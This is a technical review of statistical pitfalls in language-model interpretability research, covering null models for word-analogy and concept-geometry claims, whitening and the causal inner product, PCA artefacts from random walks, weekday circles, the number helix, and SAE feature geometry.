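*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four failure modes, and null models help with only some of them.

**Estimation error** means the result depends on the particular sample, random seed or settings, or the researcher did not correct for the number of tests. A null model that repeats the researcher's selection process identifies results that chance could produce. To learn how much a real effect varies, the researcher must rerun the analysis with other seeds and datasets.

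**Misspecification** means that even the best explanation of the chosen kind fits poorly. Suppose a linear map from activations to dates explains 5% of the variation, and none of 100 null versions explains more than 1%. The result has p = 0.0099 even though the map fits poorly. The p-value does not measure fit, so the researcher has to report the fit as well.

**Non-identifiability** arises, for example, when a network copies its input along two pathways and either one is enough to produce the output. A circuit containing either pathway alone reproduces the behaviour perfectly. Both circuits would easily beat random networks, and a null model gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

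**A mismatch between measurement and claim** occurs when, for example, a researcher shows that a probe can read a concept from the activations and concludes that the network computes it. A null model with trained embeddings and random blocks can expose this error by showing that the concept was already readable in the embeddings. The null model cannot show that the network uses the concept.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that many improvements to interpretability methods so far are statistical remedies, introduced one method at a time. Its examples include limits on how complex a probe may be, checking SAEs on separate data, and random baselines. This is its reply to researchers who may object that the faults lie in particular methods, and that better methods will fix them without a general statistical framework. Recognising these improvements as statistical would help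 researchers apply them consistently and see which problems remain.

The reply is convincing for lucky hits and missing baselines, but the objection is stronger for non-identifiability. In the network with two pathways, further null runs would never show that a circuit containing only one pathway is incomplete. Forcing the other pathway on while the input is off would show this, because the output would switch on and the circuit doesn't predict that.

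## Right angles between concept directions

The linear representation hypothesis grew out of word analogies, and researchers took several years to find a fair baseline for them. Researchers also had difficulty finding a fair baseline for a later, more ambitious claim that language models encode the hierarchy of concepts in right angles between concept directions.

### Word analogies

In 2013, Tomas Mikolov and colleagues reported that arithmetic on word vectors could complete analogies. To answer "man is to king as woman is to what?", a program computes king − man + woman and finds the word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the result. The famous answer is "queen", which fits the idea that gender is a direction.

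However, the standard software excludes the three words in the question from the possible answers. When Linzen (2016) removed this restriction in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, the nearest word was the starting word ("king" in this example) in 93% of cases and the word in the position of "woman" in another 5%. Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019) also removed it, using different vectors, in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, and accuracy on a standard test fell from 74% to 21%.

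Once the software excludes the input words, it can often find the answer without the arithmetic. For plurals, Linzen got 70% right by returning the nearest neighbour of the starting word, since "bananas" lies close to "banana". He still got 45% when he moved in the opposite direction to the supposed plural offset. Over all 14 categories, the full method scored 60% and the nearest neighbour alone 24%, so the offset contributes, but the 60% exaggerates how much.

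The restriction also distorted studies of social bias. A program that completes "man is to doctor as woman is to what?" is not allowed to return "doctor", so "nurse" is weak evidence of a stereotype. Nissim and colleagues describe a team that accidentally ran its queries backwards and still reported stereotypes, because the team picked them from lists of top answers.

These problems could mean that the vectors contain no regular relations, or only that the test is bad. Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, used a null model to distinguish the two. They took 40 relations with about 50 word pairs each and measured how parallel the offsets within each relation were. Then they shuffled the pairs, so that France might go with Beijing and China with Paris, and measured again. Their pairing consistency score is the probability that two true offsets are more parallel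 than two shuffled ones, so chance is 0.5.

| Type of relation | Mean cosine, true pairs | Mean cosine, shuffled pairs | Pairing consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection (such as plurals) | 0.295 | 0.111 | 0.851 |
| Derivation (such as adding a prefix) | 0.156 | 0.088 | 0.679 |
| World knowledge (such as capitals) | 0.198 | 0.170 | 0.559 |
| Word meaning (such as synonyms) | 0.031 | 0.015 | 0.539 |

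For world knowledge, the arrows between shuffled pairs are almost as parallel as those between true pairs. Countries lie in one region of the space and capitals in another, so an arrow from any country to any capital points in roughly the same direction. Grammatical relations clearly pass the shuffled-pair test, so part of the claim behind the analogy test was right, even though the analogy test itself was flawed.

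### The causal inner product

An analogy shows at most that a concept has a direction. To say that two concepts are perpendicular, we also need a way to measure angles, and training a language model does not provide one. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) made this problem precise in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*.

"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" defines a binary concept by pairs of words that differ only in that concept, such as "king" and "queen" for gender. The concept has a linear representation if the differences between the unembedding vectors in all such pairs point the same way. This direction provably acts as a probe: if the next word must be "king" or "queen", the log-odds between the two are a linear function of the activation's component along it. Adding a matching direction in activation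 space steers the model, changing the odds of "king" against "queen" but not the odds between, say, English and French words. Some concepts don't fit this scheme because they need more than one dimension.

A model's outputs do not determine the angle between two tokens' unembedding vectors, as an example in two dimensions shows. Suppose the vectors are (1, 0) and (1, 1), which are 45 degrees apart. An activation of (2, 3) gives the tokens scores of 2 and 5. If we replace every unembedding vector (x, y) by (x − y, y) and every activation (a, b) by (a, a + b), the two token vectors become (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are perpendicular, and the activation becomes (2, 5). The scores are still 2 and 5, and the scores for all other tokens and activations are also unchanged, so the two versions make identical predictions.

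Park and colleagues therefore choose an inner product, the rule for computing angles, that makes all causally separable concepts perpendicular. They call this a causal inner product. Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary freely without the other, as gender and language can in "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". Because perpendicularity is part of the definition, researchers can test it only with an estimate of the inner product.

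For the estimate, they assume that if we draw a word at random from the vocabulary, knowing whether it is French says little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. This assumption narrows the possible inner products but leaves d free parameters in d dimensions. They had no principle for setting these, and took the simplest choice:

⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov⁻¹ v

Here Cov is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors over the whole vocabulary. This rule is equivalent to whitening the vectors, which rescales the space so that the tokens have equal variance in every direction, and then taking ordinary dot products.

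Whitening is useful because whitened angles do not depend on which of the equivalent coordinate systems training produced. If we change coordinates with an invertible matrix A, as in the two-token example, the covariance matrix becomes A Cov Aᵀ, and the A's cancel in the formula. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue more generally that if a quantity changes when the model's function does not, it describes one set of parameters and not the function the model computes.

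### Hierarchies as right angles

"Animal" has no natural opposite, so pairs of words cannot define it. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) give such a concept a vector with a length as well as a direction. In the ideal case, every animal word, such as "cat" or "dog", has the same positive dot product with the "animal" vector, and every other word has a dot product of zero.

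Their main theorem follows from this definition. Adding the "animal" vector to an activation should make all animal words more likely without favouring mammals over other animals. The vector for "mammal" minus the vector for "animal" is the direction that separates mammals from other animals. The "animal" vector must therefore have no component along it:

animal · (mammal − animal) = 0

On this account, the vectors for "mammal" and "bird" are each the vector for "animal" plus a refinement perpendicular to it. If the "animal" vector and both refinements have length 1, and the refinements are perpendicular to each other, "mammal" and "bird" have a cosine of 0.5, because the shared "animal" vector contributes half of each one's squared length. The theory also represents a set of categories, such as mammals, birds, fish and reptiles, as the corners of a polytope, a solid with flat faces. If the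 model can vary the categories freely, the polytope is a simplex, the generalisation of the triangle and the tetrahedron.

### What random vectors do

The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions is typically about 1/√d in size. If u is a fixed unit vector and v is a random one, we can rotate the coordinates so that u lies along the first axis. The cosine between them is then the first coordinate of v. The squares of v's coordinates add up to 1 and are equal on average, so each averages 1/d. The cosine has a mean of zero by symmetry, so its standard deviation is 1/√d.

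Gemma 2B, the Google model used in the main experiments on hierarchies, has 2,048 dimensions, so the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of 0.022. The largest of a million such cosines would be about 0.11 in size, and its average is below 0.12 by the standard bound √(2 ln(2N)/d) for N cosines in d dimensions. The two directions with that cosine would still be within seven degrees of a right angle.

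Unembedding vectors in a trained model are not random, but whitening reduces their typical overlap to that of random vectors. For two words drawn at random from a centred vocabulary with covariance matrix Σ, the average squared dot product is tr(Σ²) and the average squared length is tr(Σ), where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The ratio tr(Σ²)/tr(Σ)² therefore serves as an average squared cosine. In d dimensions, its minimum is 1/d, which it reaches exactly when the variance is the same in every direction, as it is after whitening. The typical pair of whitened word vectors is therefore nearly perpendicular in any high-dimensional model, trained or not.

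Simplices are just as easy to get by chance. Three random points form a triangle unless they fall on one line, and four form a tetrahedron unless they fall in one plane. In 2,048 dimensions, any number of random points up to 2,049 forms a simplex with probability 1. If the simplex has fewer than 2,049 corners, another random point has no chance of landing inside it, because it has zero volume in the full space, as a triangle does in three dimensions.

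The right angle in the hierarchy theorem is different because it involves a difference of two vectors. Suppose a parent vector p and a child vector c have equal length L and are perpendicular. Then p · (c − p) = −L², and c − p has length √2 L, so the cosine between p and c − p is −1/√2, or about −0.71. Two unrelated concepts would therefore give a cosine far from zero, so high dimensionality alone cannot explain a result near zero.

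### The critique

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues challenged both of Park's papers in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*. They ran the published code for the hierarchy paper on three kinds of material that should have lacked the structure:

- **Emotion words.** In a plot of the plane spanned by the vectors for "sadness" and "emotion", words for joy showed much the same right angle as animal words had shown. The critics expected opposite emotions to point in opposite directions.
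- **Nonsense categories.** Five categories of about 100 unrelated objects each also produced right angles and simplices.
- **Random unembeddings.** The animal categories showed the same right angles and polytopes when random numbers replaced the model's unembedding matrix.

They explain the results with a model that has six tokens, a to f, and six dimensions. Whitening can make the six token vectors exactly perpendicular, each with length 1. Now invent a category "blegg" that contains a, b and c, and a category "rube" that contains d, e and f. Invent a subcategory of blegg called "lant" that contains only a, and another called "nant" that contains only b. Let each category's vector be the mean of its tokens:

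- blegg · lant = 1/3, because only token a is in both
- blegg · blegg = 3 × (1/3)² = 1/3
- blegg · (lant − blegg) = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0
- blegg · (lant − nant) = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0
- (blegg − rube) · (lant − nant) = 0, because rube shares no token with either

All three right angles hold even for meaningless categories. The critics' printed example fails on the third line because they wrote the category vectors as sums, which gives 1 − 3 = −2 instead of the 0 a right angle requires. Using means fixes the example, and the hierarchy paper's definition of vector length also requires them.

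Gemma 2B has about 256,000 token vectors in 2,048 dimensions, so whitening can't make them all exactly perpendicular. For random vectors, the argument still holds with errors of around 1/√d, where d is the number of dimensions.

A second effect makes nonsense categories look convincing in plots. If a category's vector is the mean of n random whitened vectors in d dimensions, each of those vectors contributes to the mean, so their projections onto its direction average about √(d/n). The projections of other words average zero, with a standard deviation of 1. For 100 words in 2,048 dimensions, √(d/n) is 4.5, so the category's words form a cluster about 4.5 standard deviations from the rest of the vocabulary, even though they have nothing in common. The projections of new words from the same "category" would average zero.

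The emotion test is the weakest part of the critique. Park's group replied that the plot didn't use an estimated vector for "joy". When they computed one from the critics' word lists, its cosine with "sadness" was 0.22. The cosine between "sadness" and the difference between the two vectors was 0.68, far from a right angle. They also argued that joy and sadness need not point in opposite directions, because some contexts make words for both more likely. But they agreed that the first version of their paper had too few baselines, and they added more.

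### The added controls

The version Park and colleagues published at the 2025 ICLR conference takes its categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy. They tested the 593 noun categories with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary, and got similar results for 364 verb categories and for the larger model Llama 3 8B. They estimated each category's vector with a variant of linear discriminant analysis, which finds a direction along which the category's words score high and vary little.

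They fitted each vector on 70% of a category's words and tested it on the held-out 30%. The theory predicts a score of 1 for words in the category and 0 for other words. Held-out members scored near 1 and random words near 0. When they shuffled the unembedding vectors among the tokens, held-out members also scored near 0. Random or nonsensical categories can't pass this test.

Replacing a category's parent with a random category made the cosine between the parent vector and the child-minus-parent vector far from zero, as expected from the calculation for unrelated vectors.

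The child-minus-parent vector was still perpendicular to the parent vector after the unembedding vectors were shuffled. Park and colleagues traced this to set inclusion, because every word in the "mammal" set is also in the "animal" set. The estimates for the two concepts therefore share those words' vectors, whatever the vectors are.

The general proof is as short as the six-token example. Let the parent category have |P| words and the child |C|, with perpendicular token vectors of length 1, and let each category's vector be its mean. The child's words are all in the parent, so the dot product of the two means is |C| × 1/(|P||C|) = 1/|P|. The parent mean's dot product with itself is |P| × 1/|P|² = 1/|P|. Hence

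parent · (child − parent) = 1/|P| − 1/|P| = 0

To remove this effect, Park and colleagues separately sampled a random 70% of the words in each category, so the parent's sample no longer contained the child's. The real vectors stayed close to perpendicular but the shuffled ones did not, and the paper calls a cosine of −0.2 "highly nontrivial" in so many dimensions.

It is indeed nine standard deviations from zero for random directions, but the sampling alone can produce it. Keep the assumptions of the proof and draw the two 70% samples independently. A word in the child category is in both samples with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so on average

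- the dot product of the parent and child means is 0.49|C| / (0.7|P| × 0.7|C|) = 1/|P|, as before
- the parent mean's dot product with itself rises to 1/(0.7|P|), because the mean now covers fewer words
- parent · (child − parent) is therefore 1/|P| − 1/(0.7|P|), which is negative

Dividing by the lengths of the two vectors gives

cosine = −0.3 / √(|P|/|C| − 0.4)

This is −0.24 when the parent has twice as many words as the child, −0.19 when it has three times as many and −0.10 when it has ten times as many. Simple means of unrelated vectors would therefore give about the −0.2 reported for shuffled vectors. The actual estimator is more complicated than a mean, so the agreement is only approximate.

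The result for real vectors is the most important, but it has a weakness because Park and colleagues expanded each category with plurals and with capitalised and lower-case forms. A random 70% sample may drop "dog" but keep "dogs" and "Dog", whose vectors are probably similar. If every word had four forms with identical vectors, the chance of a sample dropping all four would be 0.3⁴, or less than 1%, and the samples would still largely overlap in meaning. The same calculation then gives a cosine of about −0.07 instead of −0.19 for a parent three times as large as the child. Shuffling gives the four forms unrelated vectors, so the shuffled control does not reproduce this effect. The duplicates also make the held-out test easier than it looks. Splitting by dictionary word, so that all forms of "dog" stay together, would fix both problems.

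Sibling categories such as "mammal" and "bird", which share a parent, had similar vectors in the real model and nearly perpendicular ones after shuffling. Such categories have few words in common, so set inclusion can't explain the similarity. This is good evidence that the vectors reflect meaning, although any model that gives related words similar vectors would show the same pattern.

Park and colleagues also intervened on activations by adding the vector for a contrast between two parent categories. They measured how this changed the log-odds between words from the two parents, and between words from two subcategories of one parent.

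| Contrast added | Change between its own categories | Subcategories | Change between subcategories |
|---|---|---|---|
| plant → animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | mammal → reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
| fluid → solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | crystal → food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
| scientist → contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | athlete → player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

The table is weaker evidence than the held-out test, even though the large changes next to the small ones look like precise control. The vectors were fitted on all the words, including those used to measure the effect. A vector fitted this way to two sets of 100 random words each would give a change of √(20.48 + 20.48), or 6.4. The mean changes for the subcategories are near zero, as predicted, but a typical change for an individual pair of words is 1.2 in log-odds, which multiplies the odds by 3.3. A random unit direction in whitened space would also give a mean near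 zero, with a standard deviation of about 1.4 for random pairs of words. The changes also follow directly from the unembedding vectors and are the same for every context, so the table gives no evidence about what the earlier layers do.

### Which claims survive

Neither the simplices nor the near-right angles between the directions for unrelated concepts, such as gender and language, count as evidence, because random vectors produce both.

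The claim that categories have vectors which generalise to new words is much better supported. It passes a test that random vectors and nonsense categories fail, and the similarity of siblings is further evidence for it. The critique predates these controls and doesn't refute them.

The right angle between a parent vector and the child-minus-parent vector still holds, but in a narrower form that depends on whitening. When Park and colleagues centred Gemma's vectors without whitening them, the cosines were no longer close to zero. Yao and colleagues therefore reframed the dispute as a question of which inner product supports the right angles. The evidence from real vectors also needs to be checked with all forms of a word kept together.

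Nava and Wyart do part of that check and offer a simpler explanation for the pattern. Their word list keeps only unambiguous nouns that match a WordNet entry, which should remove most duplicate forms. They fitted a formula that predicts how often two words occur together from their distance in the hierarchy. For a small tree of organisms, each extra step cuts their measure of co-occurrence by a factor of about 3.4. They then built word vectors from the formula alone and repeated the test with independent 70% samples. The cosines were close to zero for both these vectors and Gemma's, but far from zero when the parents were shuffled.

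The right angles can therefore come from statistics of the text, so they do not show that the model has a special mechanism for hierarchies. Park's theorem requires exact right angles for ideal concept vectors, whereas the co-occurrence model gives cosines close to, but not exactly, zero, even without noise. No published test has been precise enough to detect this difference.

It is less clear that the whitened inner product is the right one for studying meaning. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) reports that SAEs trained on unembedding vectors without whitening found no meaningful features. This shows that some rescaling helps, but other rescalings might help as much as whitening.

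Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, tested whitening against such an alternative. They tried to carry concept directions from one language to another inside the same model by rotating one language's vectors onto the other's, with or without whitening. For the null model, they kept the variance along each axis of the token cloud but pointed the axes in random directions. Across 17 models and four language pairs, real whitening beat plain rotation 50.3% of the time and the random version did so 51.0% of the time (p = 0.95 for the difference), so the true axes gave no advantage. But both rates were close to the 50% expected by chance, so the experiment can't show whether the axes matter in tasks where whitening does help.

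Another of their results fits Park's 2023 theory better. In all 17 models, concept directions taken from activations lay disproportionately along axes where the token cloud has little variance. In the four models where they checked, differences between unembedding vectors for the same kind of concept leaned towards the high-variance axes. The theory implies this kind of contrast because a concept's activation direction is its unembedding direction multiplied by Cov⁻¹, which shrinks the high-variance components and enlarges the others.

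Whitening amplifies low-variance directions, whether or not they are useful. *Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy* (2026), a study of image encoders, found that the length of a whitened vector mostly measures the part of an input that falls outside the encoder's main semantic directions. It concluded that claims about how learned vectors are distributed need to be tested against a null with the same covariance.

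Researchers still treat near-perpendicular concept directions as a finding. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) computes whitened inner products between language concepts and takes values near zero as a sign that two concepts are separable. Unrelated directions would typically give values near zero too, so the informative values are those well away from zero.

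## Circles, helices and parallelograms in projected activations

A shape in a plot is harder to judge than an angle because the researcher first has to pick two or three dimensions out of thousands. PCA makes that choice automatically, and it can produce a smooth, regular curve from data whose only pattern is that each point lies close to the one before.

### Curves that come from PCA

In a random walk, each point is the previous point plus a random step. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, worked out what PCA does to a long walk in many dimensions. After t of n steps, the position along the k-th component is proportional to

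cos(πkt/n)

and that component holds 6/(π²k²) of the variance. The first component therefore has 61%, the second 15% and the third 7%. A simulation of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions matched these formulas closely.

The walk moves steadily from one end to the other along the first component, following c = cos(πt/n), and goes out and back along the second, following cos(2πt/n). Since cos(2πt/n) = 2c² − 1, plotting the second component against the first gives a parabola, even though every step was random.

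A researcher would wrongly conclude from the variance shares that the process stays within a few dimensions. Researchers had plotted neural network training this way and remarked that two components held most of the variance. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein made the same plots for ResNet-50-v2, an image classifier with about 25 million parameters. In the middle of training, the network's path looked much like a random walk, except that the first component was larger, as it would be for a walk with a steady drift.

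The essay *the purposeful drunkard*, by an interpretability researcher, describes how a curve in a plot of activations from layer to layer can wrongly suggest that the process has a goal and a turning point. Each layer adds an update to the activation, so the sequence of layers resembles a walk. Readers of such plots have inferred that one behaviour grows with depth while another peaks in the middle layers and fades, but a random walk also produces both patterns.

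PCA can also turn smooth noise into oscillations. Shinn's *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* demonstrates that PCA gives oscillating components for signals that merely change gradually in time or space, a result Dyer and Kording (2023) discuss in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*. Copies of one brief signal that start at different times have the same effect. A neuroscientist could mistake these oscillations for a rhythm in the brain. *Spaghetti's Shadows are Spirali-Shaped* connects the same artefact with a 1994 book on human genetics that used PCA and found periodic effects.

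One commenter on *the purposeful drunkard* suggested a permutation test that resamples the data to break their correlations. That null is too weak, because a pure random walk would also give a significant result. A better null for a plot across layers would keep the length of each layer's update, randomise its direction and repeat the PCA. Another commenter warned against dismissing every such curve. In processes that develop in stages, the turn in the second component tends to fall near the midpoint of development, so it can be meaningful, but telling whether it is requires evidence from outside the plot.

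### The circle of days

The mathematics of the random walk also helps to explain the circle of months. In a walk, the expected distance between two points depends only on how many steps separate them. Karkada and colleagues found that, similarly, how often two months occur together depends on how far apart they are in the calendar. PCA produces waves in both cases, but because the months form a closed cycle, each of their waves comes as a sine and a cosine with equal variance. Plotting one against the other gives a circle.

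PCA can produce a circle even when neighbours are only slightly more similar than other pairs. Suppose the vectors for the days of the week have a cosine similarity of 0.60 for adjacent days, 0.50 for days two apart and 0.45 for days three apart. The first two principal components then place the seven days at the corners of a regular heptagon, in calendar order, and hold 49% of the variance. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) cites work by Prieto and colleagues that also derives circular arrangements from correlations in the training data.

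Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found circles of days, months and twentieth-century years in GPT-2 small through a broad search. They grouped the entries of an SAE's dictionary into 1,000 clusters by cosine similarity, rebuilt activations from one cluster at a time, and applied PCA. They then scored up to four planes per cluster by how hard the points were to split into simpler features. The clusters for days, months and years, which they had already picked out by eye, ranked 9th, 28th and 15th. Under a second scoring rule, the months ranked 105th. These ranks only compare clusters with one another, so they don't show how high a cluster with no structure would score.

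The calendar order is better evidence against luck. Ignoring rotation and reflection, seven points can go round a circle in 360 orders, and twelve points in about 20 million. The chance that randomly placed points would be in order in at least one of four planes is at most 1.1% for the days and about one in five million for the months. Days and months also appeared in order in Mistral 7B. The order is not an artifact of PCA, but it may reflect only the co-occurrence of words.

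Engels and colleagues tested whether models use the circles by asking them questions such as what day comes two days after Monday. Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 day questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 also has the circles, but it answered only 8 and 10 correctly, about what guessing would give.

In Mistral and Llama, the researchers then fitted a linear probe that mapped the top five principal components of the day's activation onto a circle. They moved the activation to another day's position on that circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as swapping in the whole activation from a prompt about the other day. It usually worked better than swapping the top five components.

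Moving a day along a circle from the SAE also worked. At layer 8 of Mistral, it made the model favour the new answer over the old by 2.01 in log-odds, compared with 2.58 for the fitted circle. When the researchers applied both layer-8 circles at layer 6, the SAE's circle still gave 2.32, while the fitted one had no useful effect.

These experiments show that the plane encodes which day it is, but they are less decisive about the order of the days. Seven points span at most six dimensions, and the probe works in five. If those five held only differences between days, a probe could place the days on the circle in a random order and still account for 83% of the variation on average. None of the three baselines (the top five components, the whole layer and the layer's average) uses a circle with the days in the wrong order. Repeating the intervention with the other 359 orders would give an exact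 null distribution.

### A ring or seven separate points

Engels and colleagues also found that "very early on Monday" lies slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday. They took this as a sign that the circle represents time continuously. Gupta and colleagues tested that idea, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B, and their results favour seven separate states instead.

They reproduced the shifts, but clock times moved a day by at most 6.3 degrees, whereas neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "notably dusty" moved it about as much. They also used prompts that ended just before an hour, such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large move along a direction outside the ring, computed from the difference between activations for late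 and early times, changed it by one to two hours, so the model represents the time of day outside the ring.

Prompts that expressed uncertainty between two days, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", did not fill the gaps in the ring either. Their activations moved towards the centre but stayed in line with one of the two days. In web text, context shifted the activations for all seven days together. Once the researchers subtracted that shift, the activations formed seven clusters.

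Moving round the ring at layer 2 changed the model's output in steps, with little change near each day and rapid change between days. An earlier study by Wurgaft and colleagues found smooth changes, but it intervened close to the output. The steps are weaker evidence than the time-of-day experiment because part of the effect comes from the output scores of the weekday tokens. The effect shrank when Gupta and colleagues removed those tokens.

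The model may not use the circle to do the arithmetic. Gupta and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Feucht and colleagues, *Arithmetic in the wild*, which found that Llama uses base-10 addition for questions about cyclic concepts. This is compatible with the interventions by Engels and colleagues, because the model could read the starting day from the circle, convert it to a number and do the addition using another representation.

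### The number helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how three models (GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B) add numbers below 100. They took GPT-J's activations for the first 360 whole numbers and looked for periodic patterns. The strongest fast ones had periods of 2, 5 and 10, which suit a number system in base ten. They added a period of 100, partly because it was strong and partly because they expected it in base ten. Their model of the activation for a number a is a weighted sum of these terms:

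a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The straight-line term plus a single period would trace an ordinary helix, so they call the full version, which has several periods, a generalised helix. It has nine terms, but the sine with period 2 is zero for every whole number.

The shorter periods deserve more confidence than the period of 100. Between 0 and 99, the period-100 cosine completes exactly one wave, which is the second cosine that PCA gives for a random walk, and the straight-line term resembles the first. Any sequence of vectors that changes gradually would therefore tend to show both. But a wave with a period of 10 would hold only about 0.15% of the variance in a random walk of 100 steps.

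The period of 2 disappeared from the spectrum when Kantamneni and Tegmark used 361 numbers instead of 360, so detecting it depended on an analysis choice. An alternation between odd and even fits exactly 180 times into 360 numbers but not a whole number of times into 361. The mismatch lowers the peak of a pure alternation by about 36%, perhaps enough to hide it in the background. They acknowledge the problem and rely on later experiments as evidence for this period.

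In those experiments, they gave the model one sum, such as a′ + b, and replaced the activation for a′ with the helix's prediction for a. They measured how much this raised the score (logit) of the answer to a + b. They tried all combinations of the four periods and compared the helix with a polynomial, the leading principal components of the real activation, and a circular fit without the straight-line term. The table shows each method's effect at its best layer in GPT-J, as a percentage of the effect of inserting the whole real activation for a. A value above 100% means the method raised the answer's score more than the real activation did.

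| Task | Helix | Circles only | Polynomial | Principal components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 86% | 82% | 37% | 74% |
| a − 23 | 95% | 88% | 39% | 83% |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 83% | 78% | 83% | 96% |
| a × 1.5 | 66% | 62% | 62% | 85% |
| a modulo 2 | 113% | 114% | 90% | 102% |
| solve x − a = 0 | 68% | 65% | 44% | 71% |

The polynomial is the most useful comparison because it can follow any smooth curve but not fast oscillations. For addition, the helix recovered more than twice as much of the effect as the polynomial. The helix also outperformed the principal components when the researchers fitted it on 80% of the numbers and tested it on the other 20%. After they shuffled the order of the numbers, a helix with as many terms had no relevant effect on the output. Removing the helix's dimensions from the activation damaged addition about as much as removing the whole activation.

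The researchers also fitted a helix with only the period of 100 to the numbers that don't end in 3, and found that 3, 13 and so on up to 93 fell roughly where the helix predicted. This check is weaker than the others because almost any smooth curve would pass it.

For addition and subtraction, then, the helix is much more than a product of the projection. The principal components did better than the helix on division, multiplication and the equation, so they must contain something it leaves out. Kantamneni and Tegmark also proposed that models add by rotating the helices for a and b into one for a + b. They found components that fit this account but could not isolate the step that performs the rotation, and the evidence was weaker in Llama.

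A separate calculation shows why a good fit is not enough. A straight line fitted to GPT-J's number vectors accounted for nearly all the variation (R² = 0.997). Yet adding numbers by their positions on that line gave the right answer less than 20% of the time for sums up to 100, while GPT-J was right more than 80% of the time.

### Consequences for one-dimensional features

The strict form of the linear representation hypothesis holds that every feature lies along a single line. Engels and colleagues reject this. They still treat an activation as a sum of a few features, but they allow a feature to occupy a plane or a larger subspace. A feature counts as truly multi-dimensional only if it can't be split into parts that are independent, as latitude and longitude might be, or that never occur together, such as breeds of dog.

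The weekday circle is a less certain counterexample than it first appeared. If the days are seven separate states, a defender of the strict form can give each day its own direction, as with dog breeds. The directions would be correlated, but each would still be a line. This description doesn't explain the calendar order, although word statistics can.

The number helix is harder to describe in this way, because a list of 100 unrelated number directions would not predict where the held-out numbers lie. A defender could instead call each sine and cosine a separate feature, but the squares of each pair always add up to one, so the two are not independent. Whether they form one two-dimensional feature or two one-dimensional features depends on how we define a feature. But the experiments show that treating each number as a separate direction misses structure that the model uses.

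### Parallelograms, lobes and power laws

*The Geometry of Concepts* looked for structure at three scales in Gemma 2 2B, mostly among the directions in SAE dictionaries. It tested its three claims against very different nulls.

| Claim | Null | How demanding it is |
|---|---|---|
| Word pairs with the same relation form parallelograms | None reported | No test against chance |
| Features that fire together lie close together | Shuffled cluster labels; random directions | Rules out chance, but not an effect of the SAE |
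| The variance of the feature cloud follows a power law | Noise equal in all directions | Very weak |

The researchers first looked for parallelograms in SAE features and found mostly noise. They then turned to early-layer activations for word pairs with known relations, such as Austria and Vienna or Switzerland and Bern. These also made poor parallelograms, and the largest source of variation was word length, which has nothing to do with capitals. To remove such distractions, the researchers used linear discriminant analysis, which keeps the directions that best separate the relations from one another, and the parallelograms became much clearer.

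Some improvement was guaranteed, because the method uses the relation each pair belongs to when fitting the projection. Gemma 2 2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions. With fewer word pairs than that, there is generally a projection that makes all the differences within each group identical, and so forms exact parallelograms, even if the pairs were assigned to groups at random. The finding needs a test on word pairs not used to fit the projection, and a null that shuffles the pairs among the relations before each fit.

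The **lobes** are groups of features that tend to fire in the same passages, such as a group for code and mathematics. The researchers identified them from 50,000 documents without using the features' directions. They then grouped the features by direction, and the two groupings agreed at a level 954 standard deviations above the average for shuffled labels. A classifier that predicted a feature's lobe from its direction scored 74 standard deviations above the same classifier on random directions.

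Chance can't explain those figures, but the number of standard deviations depends on the sample size as well as the strength of the effect. With 16,000 independent observations, a correlation of only 0.1 would be more than 12 standard deviations from zero. The nulls also remove every link between direction and firing, including one that the SAE may create. Two entries with similar directions respond to similar activations, so they will tend to fire on the same text in almost any network. Repeating the analysis with an SAE trained on a randomly weighted network would show how much of the effect remains when the network has learned nothing.

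The null for the power law was isotropic noise, the easy null discussed earlier. The slope was −0.47 at layer 12, compared with about −0.25 in the early and late layers. It was also steeper for SAE features than for the activations themselves, so SAE training may produce part of the slope. Training an SAE on random data with the same covariance as the activations would test this.

The paper used a stricter null, a Gaussian cloud with the same covariance, to test whether the features clump together. But its account of the result is inconsistent, because it describes the middle layers as strongly clustered but also as having reduced "clustering entropy", a measure it defines to increase with clustering.

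### Does the placement of features matter?

Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* argues that the positions of features themselves carry information. The superposition hypothesis holds that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them nearly perpendicular directions. In the simplest version, any such set of directions would work, so a list of the features and when each is active would completely describe an activation space.

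The essay objects that this list would leave out the order of the days. It suggests that similar structure may be common and that researchers may have found circles first because circles are easy to see in two dimensions. It also points to maps of SAE features, in which related features form intricate neighbourhoods. It argues that these maps should look random if the list captured everything important.

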